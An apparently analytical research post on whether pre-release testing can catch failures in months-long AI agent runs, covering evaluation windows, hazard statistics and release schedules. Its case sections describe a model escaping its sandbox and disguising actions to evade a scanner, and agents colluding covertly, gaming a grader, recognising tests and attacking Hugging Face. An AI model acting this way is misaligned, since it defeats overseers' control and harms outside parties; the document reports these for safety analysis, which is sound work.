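A reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better software around it. Adler largely agreed, but said that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. If the reader is right, elicitation has no natural end, because any ceiling that testers establish before release applies only to the model with the software available at the time.

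Durations are best documented for running the tests. The fullest list is in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list, and miclchen then spot-checked and corrected it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 took three weeks. METR had its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and preliminary findings on 14 November. Both evaluations used hours-long tasks, while a single run on a three-month task would probably take days.

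Testers may also need more runs than they are used to. Anka Reuel, a PhD candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. A months-long project is likely to involve such a system, so testers would learn little from a handful of runs.

Testers then have to read the trajectories. In the engineering tests of OWE-Bench, Fable 5.2 used about 25 million tokens per hour of running time, so a 100-hour run would use 2.5 billion. Most of that is presumably the system rereading its own earlier work. If only 1% is new text, that is 25 million tokens, or about 19 million words, which would take a person about 1,250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The 1% is a guess, but even if it is several times too high, reading one run in full would take a person a large part of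 the three months that the run was supposed to save. Testers will have to read samples or have another model pick out passages, in which case their conclusions will depend on how well that model chooses.

Attacks on some safeguards can start early, because a developer can often test monitoring and filters on its previous model. Attacks on trained refusals have to wait for the new model. Published durations vary a lot. According to miclchen, outside red-teamers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, including about two and a half months before its release. One group spent two weeks testing GPT-5 only against prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in material that the model reads. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming.

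These efforts differed in staff and purpose, so they don't establish a standard length for an assessment. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also requires testers to consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective later. This partly involves predicting what attackers will do, and a longer assessment period improves that prediction only to a limited extent.

Long tasks add the most time to the schedule during repair and retesting. A laboratory can run hundreds of copies in parallel, but it can't test a repair before it has found the fault. At five times human speed, a run on a three-month task takes just over four days. A first round of tests followed by two rounds of repairs and full-length retests would take twelve and a half days of running time. In a two-week window, that leaves a day and a half to read the trajectories, find the causes and make the repairs. A fault that shows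 up after an hour can be retested in an hour, so the problem is limited to faults that appear late in a run, and nobody knows yet how common those are.

Finally, the testers report their results and the company decides whether to release the model. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. Six days is enough time to postpone a launch, but probably not enough to retrain a model and test it again.

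SecureBio sends its reports to the developer before publishing them so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let the developer hide unfavorable findings. If SecureBio thinks its access was too short, it must say so in the report and explain how that probably affected its judgment of the risk. This helps readers tell whether an assessment established how large the risk could be or only completed the procedure, but they learn this only after the access period has ended.

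Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken a significant amount of time, and Anthropic released the model without one on 5 February. An outside tester that refuses to vouch for a model is being honest about its evidence, but its refusal stops the release only if the company has agreed to that in advance.

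### The figure of 20 business days

Two documents give the number that people usually cite as the proper length of an evaluation, 20 business days. One is the *Code of Practice for GPAI*. Its Appendix 3.4 requires developers who sign the code to give testers enough time to design or adapt their evaluations, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, the appendix states that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. Systemic risks are large-scale ones, such as serious help with a biological attack.

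The other document is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio and Transluce, and that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. miclchen quotes AEF-1's slightly different wording of the number: "At least 20 business days are often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially new.

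Neither passage contains a calculation that leads to 20 rather than 15 or 40. The reasoning is that an evaluation has several stages and a competent team needs time for each. AEF-1 came out some months after the Code and may have taken the number from it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right. People who do this work do at least support the number.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, describes what testers can do in different amounts of time. It says that in one to three weeks they can use basic prompting, existing red-teaming methods and public benchmarks, which is often enough to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build their own supporting software or repeat tests that went wrong.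 With at least 20 business days, they can do these things and repeat runs often enough to get statistically sound results.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside testers, and even the lowest includes at least 20 business days. The highest level probably needs more time, because it would let testers look inside the model and change its internal activity to bring out hidden behavior, which takes longer to set up and produces more material to study. But they read the Code a little too strictly when they write that it requires 20 business days for most evaluations, since the number appears there only as an example.

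They also assume that the number of testers stays the same. A larger team could do more of the work in three weeks, especially the reading and the software. They mention that deeper access can also partly make up for a short window, because testers who see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer samples. A single long run would still take just as long with a larger team or deeper access.

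Hardly any established tests cover months-long tasks, so an assessment would need new methods, purpose-built software and repeated runs, which testers usually can't manage in three weeks.

The 20 business days were almost certainly not chosen with months-long tasks in mind. The Code dates from July 2025, when the best public models had 50% horizons of around two hours, and neither passage mentions the length of the task. The Code does require enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs", which could include runs of several days or weeks, but the Code doesn't specify a length. Because the Code makes the time depend on how new the method is, a tester could fairly argue that 20 business days is too short for the first serious assessment of a three-month task.

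Twenty business days is four weeks, or 672 hours if the system runs around the clock. In that time, a system working at five times human speed could do six three-month tasks one after another, while a system working at human speed could do only one. The design, debugging and analysis have to fit into the same four weeks.

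## Why short tests can miss what long runs do

According to premise 2, an adequate assessment must cover how a model behaves over runs as long as those in use. A longer run gives a model more time to do something wrong. If that were the only difference, testers could replace one long run with many short ones.

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in every hour it runs, however long it has been running. The probability that it fails at some point in an n-hour run is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 0.08% for 8 hours and 4.9% for 500 hours, the length of a three-month task at human speed. The long run is about 60 times as risky because it is about 60 times as long. Testers would learn as much from 63 runs of 8 hours as from one run of 500, and they could do all 63 at once in a single working day, so premise 2 is false in this case.

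Now suppose that the system never fails in its first 100 hours and often fails after that. No 8-hour run will fail, even if testers do a million of them, so premise 2 is true in this case. The dispute over premise 2 is mostly about which of these two cases is closer to reality.

The 1% limit that testers get from 299 clean runs applies only to runs as long as the ones they tested. If those lasted 8 hours each and the failure rate is constant over time, a 500-hour run is equivalent to 62.5 of them in a row. The upper limit on the chance of failure during the long run is then 1 − 0.99^62.5, or 47%.

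To bring that limit down to 1%, testers need about 18,700 8-hour runs without a failure. That is 149,500 hours in total, the same as 299 runs of 500 hours, so the shorter runs save calendar time but not computing. At the $12 to $25 per hour that Fable 5.2 and Astra cost in OWE-Bench, either plan would cost $1.8 million to $3.7 million. If failures begin only after 100 hours, the 8-hour runs can't detect them, and the money spent on those runs would be wasted.

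### Whether the failure rate rises during a run

Statisticians use the word "hazard" for the chance of failing in the next hour, given no failure so far. A common way to let the hazard change over time is the Weibull curve, in which the probability of reaching time t without a failure is:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the direction of change. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The three systems in this table all fail in 0.08% of 8-hour runs:

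| κ | Hazard during the run | Failures in 8-hour runs | Failures in 500-hour runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | falls | 0.08% | 1.4% |
| 1 | stays constant | 0.08% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | rises | 0.08% | 33% |

Testers could in principle tell these systems apart by when failures occur during the eight hours, but at a failure rate of 0.08%, they would need about 12,500 runs to see ten failures. Even a curve that fit those failure times well could not predict a fault that first appears at hour 100.

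Most research on the shape of the curve concerns failure at the task, and the results conflict. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that a constant hazard explains METR's time-horizon data well. Hamilton (2026) found this implausible because hazards in other fields are rarely constant. Human mortality, for example, is high in infancy, then falls, and rises again in old age. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, in which κ below 1 means a falling hazard, and got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then changed his mind and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on. If misconduct follows the same pattern, long runs are safer than a constant rate would suggest.

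*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes this reading, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can make the average hazard fall even when the hazard within each task stays constant. Suppose half the tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per hour and the other half 0.1%. In the first hour, the average hazard is about 5%. After 40 hours, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average has dropped to about 0.25%. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by running the same task repeatedly, but not from time-horizon curves.

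Some evidence also suggests a rising hazard. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which compared ten models on tasks of different lengths, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a task four times as long were like four short ones in a row, the model should succeed on 33% of the longer tasks (0.758⁴), but it succeeded on 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that models tend to stick to a wrong assumption once they have made it.

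The average over all ten models doesn't fit that explanation well. It was 76.3% on short tasks, and the fourth power of that is 34%, but the average was 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones. Averaging over models of very different ability makes the long-task result look better than it should, so these averages aren't good evidence for a falling hazard either.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure accelerates during a run, with success collapsing in as few as 16 steps when the system chose its own steps. I would put less weight on its projections because they give 42% success over 8 steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, although 61% to the eighth power is about 2%.

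It isn't clear how to measure the length of a run for this purpose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists tool calls, tokens, clock time, the number of agents and changes to outside systems, among other measures. In its main example, a system took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside it. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. If the hazard depends on the number of actions, a fast system will reach the dangerous part of a run in far fewer hours than a slow one. Repeated failures can also be the cause of a run's length, turning a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

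These studies measure whether a system finishes its task, but misconduct may vary with task length in a different way. METR (2026) found that systems had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Without a comparable figure for short tasks, it's unclear whether cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer. The most detailed evidence on this comes from two cases at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

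### OpenAI's long-running model

One of these cases involved the internal model built for very long runs. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the model's misconduct. The same model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.

In one failure that OpenAI describes in detail, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model tried to follow the contest's instructions. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result.

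Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it, including one from a rival company's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

Persistence can greatly increase risk. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success. A model that stops after one failed attempt and reports back to the user gets past the restriction in 1% of cases, while a model that makes up to 300 attempts gets past it in 95%. The chance per attempt may also rise as the model learns from earlier ones. A test that ends at the first failed attempt would give both models the same score.

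In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them. A scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised its actions until the scanner no longer caught them. It wrote, both to the user and in its own reasoning, that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the outcome. Testers who judge one action at a time can miss this, however many actions they check.

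OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is a plausible cause of failures that only begin late. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it often has to summarise earlier work. If the summary made on the fourth day leaves out "don't contact anyone outside the company", the model may follow that instruction for three days and then email an outsider. An 8-hour run may need only one such summary, or none.

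OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session. OpenAI reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use, so tests can capture at least some of these failures once testers know what to look for.

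Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model could stop on that machine. It did no harm partly by luck, because it timed out before it could run. Replaying known failures also can't show how the safeguards would handle new ones. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

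### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the day it connected a break-in at Hugging Face with its own agents. The break-in happened during a test called ExploitGym, in which models try to extract a hidden piece of data from a program by exploiting a specified flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once, intending to keep them isolated from one another, and gave some enough budget to run for many days.

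*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

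The first runs that the investigators studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and some agents were exchanging messages within 20 hours. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary of the same investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a method of cheating on every exercise. They could have handed in the answers and got full marks, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a grader would check how they got each answer. They spent days looking for ways to deceive that grader, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

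The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. About 80 hours after the first runs began, an agent got the company's servers to return private data. About 11 hours later, agents were running their own commands on those servers. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment after about 100 hours, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

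An 8-hour test starting from the same point would probably have ended before the first message. A three-day test would have shown extensive cheating but no break-in. This is probably the best evidence for premise 2.

But the 80 hours measure the time since the experiment began, and many of the attackers hadn't been running that long. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and Wijk and colleagues found that the ones that came across the messages during the attack joined in very quickly. For these agents, the age of the environment mattered, rather than their own running time. An 8-hour test that began on 11 July, with the messages already there, could have shown an agent joining the attack.

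Ending a run doesn't necessarily end its influence on later runs, because other agents can find the information it stored. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that unauthorised contact between agents often began when one left itself a note in a shared place and others found it. One agent passed a file of its findings to a new agent that had the same exercise and a much larger budget, and the new agent went on to direct work by hundreds of others. OpenAI had erased an earlier set of messages when it rebuilt the shared service on 6 July, but the agents had a new channel running by 8 July.

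Contact among many agents also makes rare discoveries much more likely to matter. If an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a restriction, a test of that agent will almost certainly not reveal the problem. Among 1,200 such agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way, and if it can tell the others, they can all use it.

Messages from other agents can also weaken an agent's restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that reasoned it shouldn't harm real systems outside the exercise and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and it treated this as permission and continued. Some agents refused to take part. A tester watching a single isolated agent would have seen it hesitate but missed how easily another agent could overcome that hesitation.

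OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its sandbox and join the exchange of messages. Difficulty also played a part, so this finding alone doesn't show how much of the risk comes from length. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another. Agents with an impossible exercise keep working after the others have finished, so a larger share of long runs involve impossible exercises. The time-horizon curves have the same problem of mixed tasks. To separate the effects of length and difficulty, testers would have to give agents the same impossible exercise with different time limits.

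The investigators had limited means of checking what happened. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The main events are well supported by messages, transcripts and OpenAI's own records, but explanations of the agents' behavior are less certain.

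OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may be rare in short tasks with clear instructions, but a three-month project will usually contain some steps that can't work as planned, and a company may well assign several agents to it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Misconduct of this general kind therefore isn't unique to one experiment, though nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many runs those incidents came from.

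### What shorter tests could have found

Much of the misconduct in both cases began early. OpenAI's long-running model took only an hour to get out of its sandbox. An 8-hour test is long enough for that, but it would have needed to put an obstacle in the model's way and give the model a reason to get past it. The ExploitGym agents also began cheating well before they attacked another company.

OpenAI also had warnings weeks before the break-in, and longer tests wouldn't have helped it notice or act on them. OpenAI traces the first message between agents to a training run on 12 May, and later that month an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were doing both, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face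 breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

Monitored use worked better for the long-running model, because OpenAI found the problems while only a limited group had access. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitors on the tests. It found the agents through a security alert on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach.

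A test's set-up may also matter more than its length. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and supporting software that customers get. Lengthening a run from 8 hours to 500 raises the risk about sixtyfold if the hazard per hour stays constant. A short test without the customer set-up could therefore overstate the risk to customers overall, even though it covers fewer hours. OpenAI's results were preliminary and covered one kind of misconduct, and they may not hold for a run lasting weeks.

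Short tests would be least informative about a model with a hidden long-term aim, which could behave well for 100 hours and act only when it had enough access. Alex Mallen told NPR that he sees strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks for the sake of goals far beyond the current task. If he is right, late failures in current systems come mostly from their circumstances, such as a blocked step, a forgotten instruction or a message from another agent. Testers can try to create those circumstances in the first hour of a test.

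The ExploitGym agents complicate this somewhat. Some ended their own runs, with no hope of passing, so that others could learn how the grader worked. They had taken up a shared goal within days, although it was still to pass the same test that week. That goal was much shorter-term than the very long-term ones Mallen had in mind, but an agent's aims can evidently change during a run, even if it starts without a hidden aim.

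Premise 2 is therefore too strong if it means that every test must last as long as real use. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that testers have to observe the model under the conditions that long runs create, including a long history, repeated obstacles, notes from earlier runs and other agents. They will still need some full-length runs, because they can't recreate conditions they don't yet know about. OpenAI learned which conditions mattered only after its models had encountered them.

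### When a model recognises a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in actual use. Lawrence Chan told Axios that models are increasingly learning to tell when someone is evaluating them. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

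Even a large test can then miss occasional misconduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real runs, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. It misbehaves in only 0.2% of test runs, so there is a 55% chance that 299 test runs are all clean. If they are, the testers would conclude that the rate is under 1%, when it is 2%. If the model couldn't recognise tests, the chance of 299 clean runs would be about 1 in 400.

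Longer tests don't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested, and may make this more likely. If a model has a 1% chance per hour of noticing something artificial, it will do so in about 8% of 8-hour tests and 99% of 500-hour ones. A convincing three-week test would need believable colleagues, messages and accidents throughout. What the model did before it noticed would still be informative, but the last part of the run, which was the reason for making the test so long, would be the least trustworthy. Short tests can also be recognisable, because a neat exercise with an obvious scoring rule may look like a test from the first line.

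Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The ExploitGym agents recognised that they were in a test, and OpenAI found that reasoning about the grader kept many of them working on the attack even days after they had the right answers. Testers therefore can't assume that a model that has recognised a test would behave worse in real use.

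## How much time there is before release

People who accept premise 3, that an adequate assessment takes longer than the time available before release, often cite how quickly the labs release new models. Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a new leading model about every nine and a half weeks.

| OpenAI | Released | Days since previous | Anthropic | Released | Days since previous |
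| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 84 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Mythos Preview (partners only) | 7 Apr 2026 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 63 |
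| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | 69 |

OpenAI averaged 67 days between releases and Anthropic 66, and neither company clearly sped up over the period. The last gap in OpenAI's column would have been shorter if the company had not dropped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems. According to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after that decision.

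These figures depend heavily on which models count as "leading". The table leaves out specialised coding models and cheaper ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's own list of releases includes GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, all between the last two rows of its column in the table. If those are counted, the gaps between OpenAI's releases that autumn ranged from 7 to 27 days.

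Google's releases were even closer together, with Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, according to TecAdmin. The two-day gap between Carbon and Hydrogen does not mean that Google had only two days to test Hydrogen.

### Why frequent releases needn't mean short tests

The time available to assess a model runs from when it is finished to when it is released, and this can be longer than the interval between releases. A laboratory that finishes a model every six weeks could hold each one for 26 weeks and still release one every six weeks, with four or five models waiting at any time.

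Moving to a longer wait interrupts releases once. If a laboratory that held models for two weeks starts holding them for 26, customers go 30 weeks without a new model, and then releases resume every six weeks. The laboratory could instead lengthen the wait by two weeks with each model, releasing one every eight weeks for about two years.

A laboratory that delays each release is always selling an older model. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that has waited six months has a bit less than a third of the time horizon of the newest one. Few companies would accept that gap while a rival sells its newest model.

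A wait long enough to meet the 20-business-day figure in the European code and the evaluators' standard would have a much smaller effect. An outside tester who now gets four business days would need 16 more, or just over three weeks. Even if the release were delayed by that full amount, the model on sale would have a time horizon only about 13% shorter than otherwise. Three weeks could still matter commercially. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart, so the company that launched first would have launched second if it had waited three weeks longer.

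Frequent releases cause problems for testers, who have to work on many models. The table lists 16 releases in 67 weeks, and it leaves out Google's models and the cheaper ones. An outside team that spent four weeks on each listed release, one after another, would be busy for 64 of those weeks. Andrew Freedman, who heads a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Longer waits would therefore require more testers, or testers who can work on several models at once.

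The laboratory finishes four more models by the end of a 26-week assessment. If the assessors find a fault that comes from the training method, all four may also have it and need repair.

### The long wait for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has already kept a model from the public for months while releasing others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs during training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. The company therefore reviewed its alignment for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had done so for any model. Staff got the first early version on 24 February 2026.

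Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would give the model to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work and would not make it generally available.

Ata (2026) reports in *Anthropic just released its most powerful AI model yet* that the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. This gave the public a model of this kind 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff got one on 24 February. But Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, as configurations of a new model. Mythos Preview itself was still unavailable to the public about four months after 24 February.

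Anthropic's releases hardly slowed, with gaps of 61 and 63 days on either side of Mythos Preview. So a lab can hold back one model for months and still release others at its usual pace, at least when the next model is nearly ready.

The case is weaker evidence that a laboratory will spend months on testing. Anthropic published its results on 7 April and held the model back because of them, though it said its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this. The assessment was adequate in the earlier sense that a worrying result could change the decision, but the four months don't measure how long the assessment took.

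Even the six weeks may overstate the time for testing. Staff received an early version of the model on 24 February, but Anthropic ran its reported evaluations on the final version except where it noted otherwise. Anthropic doesn't say when it finished the final version, so the time between finishing and releasing it was somewhere between almost nothing and six weeks.

The shortest wait in this case was the 24 hours before widespread internal use. A system working at five times human speed can do 120 hours of human work in that time, or about a quarter of a three-month task. At that speed, nobody could have watched the model finish such a task before Anthropic's own researchers were able to assign it one.

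AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* uses Mythos Preview to argue that delays like this can do harm. A misaligned model that automates AI research inside a company can pass its aims on to its successors. By the time one of those successors is ready for the public, it may be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, outsiders can't see what the most capable models can do. The post recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use, and its author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

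The post concedes that a delay probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse in the short term. Anthropic's reason for delay was similar, since a model that finds unknown flaws in browsers is useful to attackers as well as defenders. A longer wait before public release makes sense as a guard against misuse, even if staff already have the model. It doesn't help much with a model that might act badly on its own, because much of that danger begins with internal use.

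### How long outside testers get

The table below converts published evaluation windows into approximate business days, to allow a comparison with the 20-day figure.

| Model and release | Outside tester | Published time with the model | Business days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about seven months before release | Not stated |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
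| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | About 5 |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo | Less than a week | 5 or fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
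| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | Not stated | 8 at most |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 6 calendar days | 4 |

Most of these figures come from miclchen's AI-compiled list and deserve some caution. SecureBio (2026) confirms the GPT-5.5 dates in its own report. The Astra figure comes from a SecureBio disclosure quoted by NPR. The other rows depend on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and evaluators' reports.

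The list gives two durations for METR's work on o3, 15 days from OpenAI's system card and three weeks from METR. The two figures may be consistent, because three weeks contain 15 working days and OpenAI may have left out weekends.

None of the published windows reaches 20 business days. GPT-5 comes closest, because METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, and there were 20 business days from then until the day before release. But METR describes its evaluation as three weeks of work, and hasn't said publicly whether it could still use the model during the last few days.

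The evidence that testing periods before release are short is stronger than the evidence that they are getting shorter. In April 2025, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing while testers of o3 had only days. But METR had about three weeks with o3, three times as long as it had with GPT-4.5 two months earlier. The Financial Times's sources may have worked for other testers, and individual experts may not have had GPT-4 for the full six months.

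Most of the short windows in 2026 were given to SecureBio and the two government institutes, which do different work from METR's. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from six business days with Opus 4.5 to three with Opus 4.6, but two models are too few to show a trend. Developers also don't publish most windows, so the ones in the table may not be typical. Some testers did tell Axios that they now get days instead of weeks.

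### What the short windows left out

With Astra, SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days. NPR reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got only four.

SecureBio's account of its work on GPT-5.5 gives an idea of how much testing can be done in eight calendar days. SecureBio ran its question sets and its tests of longer biology tasks, and three experts with doctorates spent about 22 hours in total questioning two checkpoints by hand. It didn't systematically test how well the safeguards resisted attempts to bypass them, and said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could do so.

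SecureBio's access ended on 9 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. A developer needs some of those two weeks to read the results and act on them, but the release date alone doesn't explain why SecureBio had only eight days. Access could have started earlier, or SecureBio could have kept testing while OpenAI dealt with the first findings.

OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, 13 days before the general release. SecureBio reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it tested the safeguards only after this limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. A weak result can still delay or change the general release if it arrives within those 13 days, but the trusted organisations already have the model.

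According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. The institute completed four tests in which the model only answered questions, but it could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, which bear most directly on long tasks. It said that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

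The institute also had early evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read in the later turns of a multi-step test. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing. Both problems would make a months-long run harder to supervise. The testers therefore had a specific reason to look at longer runs, but they ran out of time.

Apollo's decision not to give Claude Opus 4.6 a formal assessment is a similar case. Apollo got its first checkpoint on a Saturday and a second one the following Monday, which left eight business days before the release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than these dates suggest. Its refusal is a practical example of premise 3, but it doesn't show how much time Apollo would have needed.

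Running a months-long task could take up most or all of such a window. At five times human speed, a three-month task takes 100 hours. SecureBio had Astra for six calendar days, or at most 144 hours, so one such run would have left less than two days for setting up, reading the trajectory and writing the report. The run would not fit into three working days unless the tester also had access over a weekend. At ten times human speed it would take 50 hours and just about fit, but would leave too little time for the rest of the work.

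### What developers reply

Developers can answer that the time given to outside testers is only a small part of the testing. The testing of Astra supports this. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports worrying results from internal tests of the model over the previous few days. The release came 27 days later (19 business days), so OpenAI's staff had at least about five times as long to test the model as SecureBio did.

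If a model works at five times human speed, the full-length runs and retests in the earlier example would take twelve and a half days, so 27 days would leave about two weeks for reading and repairs. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker for a developer's own teams than for outsiders, if the model is fast and the developer has prepared the tasks in advance. A model that works at human speed would need 21 days for a single round.

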